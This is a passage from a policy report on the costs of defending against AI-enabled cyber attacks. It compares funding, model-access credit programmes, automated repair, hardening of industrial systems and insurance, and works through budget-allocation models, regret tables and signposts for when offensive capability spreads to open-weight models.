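Accrediting even an ordinary classified facility typically takes 12 to 18 months, and Area Development reports that new rules could double that. Chips with the right security features take years to develop. The task force therefore wants laboratories to do the slow work first, so that they can move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

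### Government budgets for hunting intruders

Governments don't publish the price of a single search for intruders, and their budgets combine these searches with other work. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $5 million the year before. Only part of this would pay for searches. The command expects its needs to fall to $124 million in 2028 and to about $50 million in each of the two years after that.

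Civilian agencies would get less money. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by $386 million and its staff by 867, to 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The part of CISA that hunts for intruders and manages vulnerabilities would lose $15.2 million, and the regional offices $42 million. CISA would have $2.49 billion left, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications, while the Pentagon requested $12.1 billion for cyber programmes that include weapons security and military infrastructure, according to MeriTalk.

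These are requests, which Congress can change. If it approved them, local utilities would have fewer federal advisers just as open-weight models were catching up with GPT-6 Astra.

### Credits and grants during the interval

AI companies pay for most of the early access they give defenders, largely with their own products. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations (*Claude Project Glasswing*). Of the donations, $2.5 million is for two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million is for the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In August, Anthropic added a fund with another $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

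OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in April (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). In September, it announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water utilities, power grid operators, local governments and small banks get priority. The six months end in early March 2027, around when an open-weight model may match GPT-6 Astra.

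These totals probably overstate what the companies give up, because credits are valued at the model's list price, which is more than the developer spends to serve the requests. Credits also pay mainly for searching, which is no longer the bottleneck. Maintainers need to be paid in cash to check reports and write fixes, but cash made up about 3 per cent of Anthropic's $139 million.

The human work may be affordable. In early November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If each of the other 4,458 needs two days of work at $1,000 a day, the whole backlog would cost about $8.9 million, less than a tenth of the $100 million Anthropic set aside for Glasswing credits. These labour figures are guesses, but even if each flaw took five times as long, the total would still be less than the credits. However, more funding would not immediately create more people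 who know an obscure program well.

### The price of a repaired flaw

The best-known price for automatic repair comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task. It compares this with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. But repairing a flaw cost more than $152 on average, because a successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, or a correct judgement on somebody else's report, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw.

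DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total computing in the final at $359,000, of which language models accounted for $82,000. The seven systems together patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, so each repaired flaw cost about $6,650. A buyer running one system might pay less, because all seven teams searched the same code. (The $152 seems to count only the language models. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, which is implausibly many for seven teams, while $82,000 gives about 540.)

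Development and human checking add to the cost of computing. DARPA (2024) planned $29.5 million in prizes alone, about 82 times the computing bill for the competition's final. DARPA later set aside $1.4 million to pay finalists for work on software in real use, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each flaw cost DARPA roughly $4,000 if it paid the maximum once for each project, or about $17,000 if it paid out the full $1.4 million.

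### Two AI-assisted rewrites

Rewriting a large program in a memory-safe language used to be too expensive for most owners. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to the memory-safe language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the project had unusually good access to the model.

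GitHub took about three and a half months to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $250,000 a year each, a team of six would have cost $2.25 million over eighteen months. The $120,000 leaves out the wages of the engineer and the supporting team, but the saving is still very large.

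Both companies were rewriting their own programs and could ask the people who had built them. An old open-source library may have few tests and many users who depend on its quirks. Herbie Bradley's proposal *The Great Refactor* (2025) asks for about $100 million to convert 100 million lines of critical open-source code to Rust by 2030, or about a dollar a line. If AI can write the code for 15 cents a line, that leaves 85 cents for testing, review and persuading maintainers to adopt the result, which are probably the harder parts.

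### Why old industrial systems cost more

A pump controller is much harder to rewrite than Bun. The source code may be unavailable because the manufacturer has closed, and the device may have too little memory for newer software. A change to a safety system also needs new tests and sometimes a regulator's approval.

A company can update 10,000 laptops overnight from one office, but a crew has to visit a pumping station to replace its controller. Suppose a water company has 200 stations with one controller each, and a crew can replace two controllers a day. At $5,000 per controller and $1,500 a day for the crew, the job takes 100 working days and costs $1.15 million, even if the new software is free.

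For similar reasons, isolating a control system has no standard price. If a factory spends $200,000 on equipment and engineering and then shuts down for two days, losing $150,000 a day, lost output accounts for $300,000 of the $500,000 total cost. The owner could avoid most of that loss by doing the work during planned maintenance, but might have to wait a year.

Operators pay most of these bills. The federal office for cybersecurity and emergencies in the energy sector had $200 million for the whole country in 2025. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $160.2 million.

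### Small organisations and insurance

The main US programme for local defenders, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, provided $1 billion over four years from 2022. States had to pass at least 80 per cent on to local governments, and the country has about 90,000 of them. An equal split would give each about $2,200 a year, enough for backups and login keys but not for a security employee. The money would buy more if many local governments pooled it in a shared service.

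The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that organisations meet a minimum security standard. In 2025 a certificate cost the smallest firms £320 plus tax, and it came with £25,000 of cyber insurance for most British organisations with a turnover below £20 million. The fee covers the assessment and the insurance, but firms pay separately for any improvements they need to pass.

The reinsurer Munich Re estimated global cyber insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2024. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that total cybersecurity spending would reach $213 billion in 2025, so insurance is a small part of what organisations pay. A public backstop might cost the government nothing for years and then several billion dollars in a week.

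### The prices compared

The table gives the best available price for each hedge. The lead times for proposals assume that somebody funds them.

| Hedge | Price and what it includes | Lead time | Payer | Period served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites (Institute for Progress proposal) | 2 to 3 years or more | Government, with industry | Concentrated |
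| Hunting for intruders | $138 million requested for 2027, for all AI in US military cyber operations (Breaking Defense) | Months | Government | Mainly concentrated |
| Isolating control systems | No standard price; $500,000 in the invented factory example | Months to years | Operators | Both |
| Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash (Anthropic, 2026) | Weeks | Anthropic | Interval |
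| Open-source security fund | $35 million in credits (Anthropic, 2026) | Weeks to months | Anthropic | Interval |
| Daybreak | $1 billion in access, training and support (OpenAI, 2026) | Weeks, with use over six months | OpenAI | Interval |
| Automatic repair | About $6,650 per flaw, computing only (from DARPA figures, 2025) | Weeks to months | DARPA in the contest, otherwise suppliers | Mainly diffused |
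| Help for local governments | $1 billion over four years in US grants | Months to 2 years | Mainly federal taxpayers | Diffused |
| Basic certificate and insurance | From £320 plus tax (Cyber Essentials, 2025) | Weeks | The organisation | Diffused |
| Memory-safe rewriting | 15 cents a line for AI alone (GitHub, 2026); $1 a line in Bradley's proposal (2025) | Months to years | Owners, or government for shared code | Both |

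Governments and a few rich companies pay for most of the measures suited to the period when only a few actors have offensive AI capability. After it spreads, clinics, utilities and volunteers, who have the least money, pay much of the cost.

### Two earlier repair programmes with deadlines

In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001 on year-2000 repairs. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The federal government's share was more than $8 billion. Both figures would be nearly twice as large in today's prices.

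Those repairs were easier to justify than defences against AI. Everyone knew the date, the errors were all of the same kind, and a bank that ignored them would have suffered from its own broken software. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented more or the country overspent, much as they now argue about the PHP emergency.

Quantum-resistant encryption is a closer comparison, because nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. The US government set 2035 as its target for moving to new methods anyway. In July 2024 the White House estimated that the move would cost about $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, in 2024 dollars. The figure covers the most important federal systems but excludes national security systems, state governments and private companies. A good part of it is for replacing equipment that can't run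 the new encryption.

Spread evenly, $7.1 billion is about $650 million a year, roughly a quarter of CISA's proposed budget. That pays for one change to one government's systems. Defending against offensive AI has no end date, because new models keep appearing and programmers keep introducing flaws, so most of its costs will recur.

### Costs that budgets leave out

Hurried updates can cause outages. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is more than twice CISA's proposed budget for 2027, and no security budget had included it. Banks and airlines that took their websites offline during the PHP emergency also lost business, though no attacker had broken in.

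Restricting a model disadvantages defenders who can't use it. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had helped a bank in the Glasswing programme stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Banks outside the programme didn't have that help, and nobody counts the losses they might have avoided.

Keeping models closed also means that more people have to pay for training or go without. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that reproducing a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions of dollars to train cost less than $10 million three years later. If 100 universities and firms each spent $5 million to replace one model they could no longer download, they would spend $500 million in total. Most would give up instead, leaving outside researchers with fewer models to examine.

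The burden of surveillance is harder to quantify. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, employees with the most access face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave. Many frontier laboratories depend on foreign staff, some of whom might refuse or fail the vetting. Vetted outside users also give up privacy, because the developer keeps records of their work, and those records may include the weak points of their own networks. Toner warns of controls that become more intrusive every year, which suggests that this burden would grow as the capability became cheaper to reproduce.

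### Why firms spend too little

Murphy and Stone suggest that companies decide how much to spend on security by estimating what an attack would cost them. An attack also harms others, such as patients whose records leak, and the company is rarely liable for that harm. Economists call such harm an externality.

Let *C* be the yearly cost of a security measure and *d* the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of a breach. A breach costs the firm *F* and everyone else *O*. The firm buys the measure only if *dF* > *C*, but society gains whenever *d*(*F* + *O*) > *C*. When *C* is between *dF* and *d*(*F* + *O*), a sensible firm won't buy the measure even though society would gain from it.

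A hypothetical clinic could spend $50,000 a year to reduce its chance of a breach from 10 to 4 per cent. A breach would cost the clinic $400,000 and its patients $1.6 million. The measure would save the clinic only $24,000 a year in expected losses, so the clinic doesn't buy it, even though it would save the clinic and its patients $120,000 together. Any of three policies can change the clinic's decision.

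| Policy | Clinic's expected saving | Clinic's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $50,000 | Doesn't buy |
| Subsidy of $30,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | Buys |
| Liability for half of patients' losses | $72,000 | $50,000 | Buys, if it could pay the damages |
| Regulation with an expected fine of $40,000 | $64,000 | $50,000 | Buys, if inspectors check |

A subsidy lowers the price of security measures, which suits organisations that have no money to spare. But taxpayers may also pay for measures that firms would have bought anyway, and protection may lapse when the grant ends. Free model credits are also a subsidy, but they don't help a clinic that has nobody to use them.

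Liability makes the firm count other people's losses, but it works poorly when the firm is too small to pay for them. If the clinic has only $700,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected saving is at most $42,000 and it still doesn't buy. A large software supplier can pay, which is another reason to put liability on suppliers. Courts also need to know what counts as reasonable care, and CNAS wants the federal government to clarify this for harms from frontier AI.

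Regulation sets a minimum level of security, whatever a firm thinks of the risk. In January 2025 the US health department proposed stricter security rules for health organisations, including network segmentation and faster patching. It estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Hospitals would have to pay first, but much of the cost would eventually fall on patients and insurers. A rule without funding or inspectors might achieve little, as happened when British officials told NHS trusts to stop using old software before the WannaCry attack.

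AI laboratories underinvest for similar reasons. In an example from the Institute for Progress proposal, a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war, and the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind its rivals. A rule for all American laboratories would remove that disadvantage among them, but they could still fall behind Chinese laboratories. Thiergart suggested rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for laboratories that reach a given security level. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a common standard that governments could require when buying AI services and insurers could use to judge risk.

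## How to divide effort between the two periods

A planner who knows what each hedge costs still has to decide how to divide spending between protecting a few critical targets from states and hardening thousands of ordinary organisations. The right division depends on how attackers choose victims, how soon each measure starts to work, and how likely the capability is to spread before the measure takes effect.

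### How attackers choose their targets

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare defending sites against chance with defending them against an enemy who picks the target. The best policy against chance is to put money where each unit removes the most expected loss, while the best policy against such an enemy is to spread the money so that the worst remaining loss is as small as possible.

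An invented example shows how differently these rules can divide the same budget. A government has 30 units of money to protect two sites. An attack on a power control centre would cause a loss of 100 units, and each unit spent there reduces that loss by 2. An attack on a records office would cause a loss of 60, and each unit spent there reduces it by 3. If opportunists are equally likely to attack either site, each unit prevents more loss at the records office, so the government spends 20 units to protect it completely and the other 10 on the control centre. But a hostile state would then attack the control centre and cause a loss of 80. To defend against the state, the government should spend 26 units on the control centre and 4 on the records office, which leaves a loss of 48 from an attack on either site.

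| Rule | Control centre / records office | Loss if a state chooses | Average loss if either site is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most expected loss per unit | 10 / 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Reduce the largest remaining loss | 26 / 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Spend in proportion to the possible loss | 18.75 / 11.25 | 62.5 | 44.4 |

The proportional rule is common in practice, but as Golany and colleagues point out, it isn't optimal against either kind of attacker.

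"Largest loss" needs care because an attacking state may value a target differently from its owner. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) analyses a defender who spends first and an attacker who then picks a site. The defender does best by making the attacker's most attractive option as unattractive as possible, even when the attacker's gain doesn't equal the defender's loss. A ministry should therefore start with what the other state wants, such as stopping troop trains in the first week of a war, not just what would be most expensive to repair.

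*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* includes a set of models that add a recovery move. The defender invests, the attacker observes and strikes, and the defender then uses whatever it has stockpiled, such as vaccines. In cyber defence, backups and practised manual operation are the equivalent of the stockpile. The models assume that the attacker can see large investments, which is reasonable for a state already inside the network, though such an attacker may not spot a decoy.

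Criminals look for weak victims, so a gang that finds one clinic well protected may attack the clinic next door, leaving the region no safer. The rule that treats attacks as random still works fairly well against many opportunists, provided the planner counts losses across all the clinics and not only at those that got money. Measures that protect every site at once avoid the problem. Powell (2007) treats these as a separate case in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, giving border defence and intelligence as examples. Fixing software that every clinic uses also protects them all, against states as well as criminals.

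### How much protection is worth buying

The best-known result on the size of a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *v* be the chance that an attack on some set of information succeeds, and *L* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the firm's net gain is

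[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that this point always comes before *z* reaches *vL*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. For these families, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss, and usually much less.

Suppose *L* is $400,000 and *v* is 50 per cent, so the expected loss is $200,000. With one of their functions, *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/100,000), the best spending is about $41,400, or 21 per cent of the expected loss. An attack would still have a 35 per cent chance of success. The firm could lower that chance further, but each extra dollar spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

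More vulnerable systems don't always justify more spending. With the other family of functions and the same *L*, Gordon and Loeb find that spending is worthwhile only when *v* is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the system is safe enough, and above it the first dollars achieve too little. An ancient hospital server may be above that range, and if so, it would be better to isolate or replace it than to buy another security product for it.

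The ceiling depends on strong assumptions. Gordon and Loeb model a single period, a threat the firm can't influence, and a firm that cares only about average losses. They also assume that returns diminish smoothly and that new measures have no fixed costs. They explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, so the 37 per cent figure is unsuitable for setting a power grid's budget. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) acknowledges that later researchers found cases where the ceiling fails, and it describes an extension that counts losses to other people. The hypothetical clinic has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $400,000 and its patients $1.6 million. Its own losses justify spending at most about $14,700 a year, while everyone's losses together justify up to about $73,600. The $50,000 measure that the clinic refused to buy is above the first limit but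 within the second.

### When waiting for attacks is cheaper

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model decides only once how much to invest in security. Real defenders can watch which attacks succeed and respond, and Böhme and Moore ask when that is the better policy in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010). Their defender faces 25 possible threats and has only rough estimates of what each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

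| Uncertainty about attackers' costs | Defences bought at the start, if there is only one chance | Defences bought at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack, if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who must choose all its defences at once, with very little idea of which attacks are coming, buys none. If it can respond later, it buys a few defences now and adds others as attacks show which ones it needs. At moderate uncertainty, being able to respond raises the return on security spending from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent, because the defender spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried.

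British banks went through something like this after they introduced chips and PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved faster than the banks had forecast to foreign cash machines and to purchases where the card isn't present. Many banks then began issuing card readers for online payments.

Waiting makes sense only if the defender can notice an attack, afford the loss, and have a defence ready before the next one. In Böhme and Moore's figures, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. But a state that hides in a power company's network for five years reveals nothing until it acts, and its first attack may be disastrous. If thousands of clinics are attacked in one week, they have no time to learn from one attack before the next. Waiting is therefore sensible for a bank deciding which of many ordinary kinds of fraud to defend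 against, but reckless for a pumping station. Böhme and Moore also acknowledge that they leave out the harm to everyone else, so a government should want more early spending than their defender chooses.

Defenders can also reduce the uncertainty before an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include searching for flaws before a product is released, which shows the defender where the weak points are and makes attacks more expensive.

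### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A government has 100 units to spend today and plans for the next 36 months. Targeted attacks by states cost the country 3 units a month throughout. Mass attacks cost 10 units a month once the capability spreads.

The government spends *x* units on critical targets and *y* = 100 − *x* on broad hardening. Protection of critical targets takes effect in month 6 and cuts the targeted loss by the fraction 0.08√*x*. Broad hardening involves far more organisations, so it takes effect only in month 18, when it cuts the mass loss by the fraction 0.08√*y*. Each extra unit helps less than the one before. Spending 25 units cuts a loss by 40 per cent, and spending all 100 cuts it by 80 per cent.

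Protection of critical targets works for 30 months, so it saves

3 × 30 × 0.08√*x* = 7.2√*x*

Let *H* be the number of months in which mass attacks are happening and the hardening works. It saves

10 × *H* × 0.08√*y* = 0.8*H*√*y*

The best split is the one where the last unit saves as much in one programme as in the other. The last unit spent on critical targets saves 3.6/√*x*, and the last unit spent on hardening saves 0.4*H*/√*y*. Setting these equal gives

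*y*/*x* = (*H*/9)²

If the capability spreads in month 6, the hardening still can't help until month 18, so *H* is 18 and *y* should be four times *x*. If it spreads in month 24, *H* is 12 and the ratio of *y* to *x* should be 16 to 9.

| When the capability spreads | Loss with no defences | Best split *x*/*y* | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 408 | 20/80 | 161 |
| Month 24 | 228 | 36/64 | 120 |
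| Never | 108 | 100/0 | 72 |
| Even odds of month 6 or never | 258 on average | 50/50 | 102 on average |

With even odds, the expected saving from hardening is half of 14.4√*y*, or 7.2√*y*. The formula for critical targets is the same, so the best split is equal. More generally, if the capability spreads in month 6 with probability *p* and otherwise never spreads, the best ratio *y*/*x* is 4*p*². A planner who thinks early spread has a 75 per cent chance would spend 31 per cent of the money on critical targets and 69 per cent on hardening. One who thinks it has a 25 per cent chance would spend 80 per cent on critical targets and 20 per cent on hardening.

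The exact date when the capability spreads often doesn't matter. Any date up to month 18 gives the same 20/80 split, because the hardening won't be ready before then. Officials therefore don't need to settle whether the capability will spread in month 6 or month 15 to make this decision.

The example treats the budget of 100 units as fixed. If unspent money were worth its full value elsewhere, the government shouldn't spend it all. If the capability never spread, spending 100 units on critical targets would avoid only 72 units of loss, and the best amount to spend would be about 13. If it spread in month 6, the best total would be about 65.

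After choosing the split, the government still has to decide which sites get the money. Within *x*, it should keep reducing the largest loss a state could still cause, and within *y* it should buy whatever removes the most expected loss per unit spent.

### What drives the answer

Changing one figure at a time shows which estimates deserve the most work. In each row below the capability spreads in month 6.

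| Change | Best split *x*/*y* | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20/80 | 161 |
| Hardening works from month 12 | 12/88 | 205 |
| Hardening works from month 24 | 36/64 | 120 |
| Hardening works from month 30 | 69/31 | 87 |
| Mass attacks cost 5 a month | 50/50 | 102 |
| Mass attacks cost 20 a month | 6/94 | 297 |

A long lead time can reverse the decision. If hardening takes 30 months, most of the money should go to critical targets even though mass attacks cause much greater losses, because the hardening would protect people for only the last six months of the plan. A longer plan would favour hardening more because it would count the later benefits. Shortening the lead time from 18 to 12 months avoids another 44 units of loss. The government would have to increase its whole budget by 62 per cent to get the same result by spending more.

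Halving the estimate of the mass loss moves the split from 20/80 to 50/50, as halving the probability of spread does. The split is this sensitive because, with square-root returns, it depends on the square of the ratio between the two periods' expected losses. If returns diminished faster, the best split would stay closer to the middle. Nobody has measured how returns diminish in national cyber defence, so a planner should distrust any model, including this one, that gives a split to the nearest per cent.

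The example also treats the two programmes as separate, but in practice they overlap. Faster patching at ordinary companies also closes routes that states use, such as the Ukrainian tax program through which attackers entered. Counting that benefit would shift some money towards hardening.

### What a month of delay is worth

Money can also go towards delaying the spread, through better protection of model weights or staged access. Until month 18, each month of delay saves the full 10 units, because the hardening doesn't work yet. After that, each month of delay saves only about 2.8 units if 80 units were spent on hardening, because mass attacks then cost less.

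Moving the date from month 6 to month 18 would therefore save 120 units, while moving it from month 18 to month 30 would save about 34. If a programme of restrictions imposes a total burden of 5 units a month, including the harm to defenders who lose access, it is worthwhile until month 18 but not afterwards. But if the hardening finishes six months late, delay keeps its full value for those six months.

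A government that relies on restrictions and never pays for hardening is in a worse position. Each month of delay is still worth 10 units to it, so it can never safely let the restrictions lapse, even though, as Toner argues, they become harder to enforce every year.

### Choosing without reliable odds

Even odds were an assumption, and a planner may have no good basis for any particular odds. The planner can instead compare plans by regret, which is how much more the best plan would have saved, given what actually happened. The table gives the regret in units for five splits.

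| Split *x*/*y* | Spread by month 18 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 |
| 36/64 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.9 | 28.8 |
| 50/50 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 21.1 |
| 62/38 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| 100/0 | 89.0 | 48.0 | 14.5 | 0 |

A split of about 62/38 gives the smallest worst-case regret across two scenarios, one where the capability spreads at month 6 and one where it never spreads. At that split, the regret is 15.4 units in both scenarios. Spending more on hardening would increase the regret if the capability never spreads, and spending less would increase it if the capability spreads at month 6.

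This rule implicitly assumes a probability. A planner minimising expected loss would choose 62/38 if early spread had a 39 per cent chance, so anyone confident that it is more likely than that should put more effort into hardening. The result also depends heavily on which cases are in the table. Without the "never" column, the split with the smallest worst-case regret is about 40/60, and its worst-case regret is only about 4 units.

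"Never" is now hard to defend for cyber attack, because evaluators in 2026 found open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, and the plan covers three years. A planner who accepted the example's other figures would therefore choose a split between 20/80 and 40/60. Putting everything into critical targets risks a regret of 89 units, by far the largest in the table.

RAND researchers have developed this way of thinking into a method called robust decision making. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test a strategy against a very large number of possible futures instead of predicting one, then revising the strategy after finding the conditions in which it fails. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the military budget question of which mix of munitions to buy. The regret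 table is a very small version of this kind of analysis, with four futures. A full analysis would also vary the losses, lead times and returns on spending across thousands of futures.

### Buying what helps in every case

When the odds are unknown, money should go first to no-regret measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that, across AI policy, the United States should prioritize measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep the country's later options open.

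The worked example can be used to test such measures. Suppose tested backups cost 10 units, start working in month 3 and cut the remaining losses of both kinds by 10 per cent. Starting from a 50/50 split, the government takes 5 units from each programme, leaving each with 45. If the capability never spreads, the backups save about 5 units and the two programmes together save 2.6 less than before. If it spreads in month 6, the backups save about 25 and the programmes save 7.8 less. The government gains in both cases, so it can decide to fund the backups without knowing when the capability will spread.

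A measure that merely does some good in both cases could fail this test, because the same money might do more elsewhere. Automatic updates, offline backups and practice at operating manually probably pass it for most organisations.

### Cheap options

An option is a small investment now that makes a large measure quicker or cheaper later. Options for hardening could include a complete list of the equipment in every water utility, a contract that lets a ministry order 10,000 hours of repair work at an agreed price, or a tested design for isolating a control network. These don't protect anybody yet, but each shortens the lead time by months. Since cutting the lead time by six months was worth 44 units in the example, a government could spend quite a lot on such preparations and still gain if early spread is at all likely.

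*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, describes how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used options in the 1980s. Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. One threat to prices was a political thaw that would let the Soviet Union sell more gas to Europe. Without predicting the thaw or cancelling the platform, Shell worked harder to reduce the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

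Holding money back is the simplest option, but how much it helps depends on lead time. Suppose the government in the example learns in month 6 whether the capability has spread and can then spend whatever it has kept. If hardening takes 18 months, the best plan at even odds keeps back only about 14 units, and the expected saving barely rises, from 101.8 to 102.1. If hardening took three months, the best plan would keep back about 71 units, and the expected saving would rise from 139.9 to 147.5. A reserve is therefore useful for measures that work quickly, but it mostly just delays slow ones.

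### Tying large commitments to signs

Large commitments that fail the no-regret test should depend on events. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar and colleagues start with the assumptions behind an existing plan and look for those that are important and likely to fail. Dewar calls the important ones "load-bearing" in a later book of the same title. Many cyber plans rest on the assumption that only states can carry out long attacks on well-defended networks.

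For each such assumption, the planner identifies shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts. Shaping actions, such as protecting model weights, are meant to keep the assumption true. Hedging actions, such as broad hardening, prepare for its failure. Signposts are events that clearly show the assumption is weakening.

Dewar and colleagues then ask whether an action can wait for its signpost. If the signpost will appear early enough to leave the lead time the action needs, the planner can wait. If it will appear too late, or there will be no warning, the planner can wait only if the action still works after the failure. Otherwise the planner has to start the action now.

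For cyber attack, this test is hard to pass. The clearest signpost for spread is the release of a capable open-weight model, but that comes on the day of the spread. A useful warning has to come from closed models, which at recent lags give roughly four to seven months, less the time needed to notice and decide. A ministry can wait for that warning before ordering offline backups, but an 18-month hardening programme has to start sooner, so the ministry must fund at least part of it on probabilities alone. Generous and colleagues describe an even larger mismatch in military planning, where modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

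A good signpost is also hard to misread and hard to fake. A developer's announcement is weak in both respects, since the company may exaggerate a model's abilities to sell it or understate them to avoid regulation. Results from an outside evaluator are better. A lack of reported attacks is a poor sign of safety, because undetected break-ins also go unreported.

The table lists possible signs and the shift each should trigger. The thresholds are judgements, and a planner should set them before the event, when nobody is yet attached to an answer.

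| Sign | Shift |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator reports that a closed model has taken over a hardened network with active defenders | Count four months from the model's release. Fund every measure that can be ready by then, and sign the contracts for slower ones |
| An open-weight model completes Zero Energy, or a test as hard, in at least three of ten tries | Treat that capability as diffused. Spend the reserve on broad hardening and stop paying to delay that level |
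| Credible evidence that someone has stolen or leaked the weights of a leading model | Act the same day as if the capability had spread. Patch urgently and take unneeded systems off the internet |
| Two evaluations in a row put the lag below three months | Bring forward hardening, and stop relying on access programmes to give defenders time |
| Two evaluations in a row put the lag above twelve months, or the main open-weight developers stop publishing their best models | Move part of the uncommitted money to critical targets and to early access for defenders |
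| Attackers regularly exploit new fixes sooner than the organisation installs them | Pay for faster installation before buying any new security product |
| Police or insurers confirm several ransomware cases in which criminals ran an open-weight model | Expand shared services and reserve repair firms in advance |
| Searchers find a state's hidden access at a site with no intelligence value, or a military crisis begins | Move staff to hunting for intruders, isolating control systems and practising manual operation |

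Some of these signs may appear together. In a crisis just after an open-weight release, a government would face both kinds of attack, and both programmes would need the money it had counted on moving from one to the other. The plan should therefore set out which sites come first if two signs appear in the same month.

It makes sense to start hardening on fairly thin evidence and to require stronger evidence before cutting it. In the example, hardening takes 18 months and protecting critical targets takes six, so a planner who wrongly delays hardening has much more trouble catching up. The regret is also larger, at 89 units for choosing 100/0 when the capability spreads early, compared with 39.8 for choosing 20/80 when it never spreads.

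A hospital group can't evaluate AI models, so somebody else has to watch for the signs. Just Security recommends that US intelligence agencies make tracking autonomous attack agents, and adversaries' use of them, a formal priority. It also recommends that evaluators test models with realistic, multi-stage attacks and keep the tests private so that developers can't train models to pass them. The government would still have to publish enough of the results for a water utility to know that a threshold had been crossed.

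A sign is useful only if the government can fund its response when the sign appears. Dewar and colleagues note that in the US Army's planning system of the early 1990s, even a near-term action couldn't affect the budget for the first two years. Under such a system, a government that saw an open-weight model match GPT-6 Astra in spring 2027 couldn't start paying for its response until 2029. Legislators can avoid this delay by approving the money in advance and specifying the event that must happen before it is spent. They may not want to, because governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise, as Generous and colleagues observe. Conditional approval should be easier to accept, because the government spends the money only if the event happens.

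## How the plan differs for biological attack

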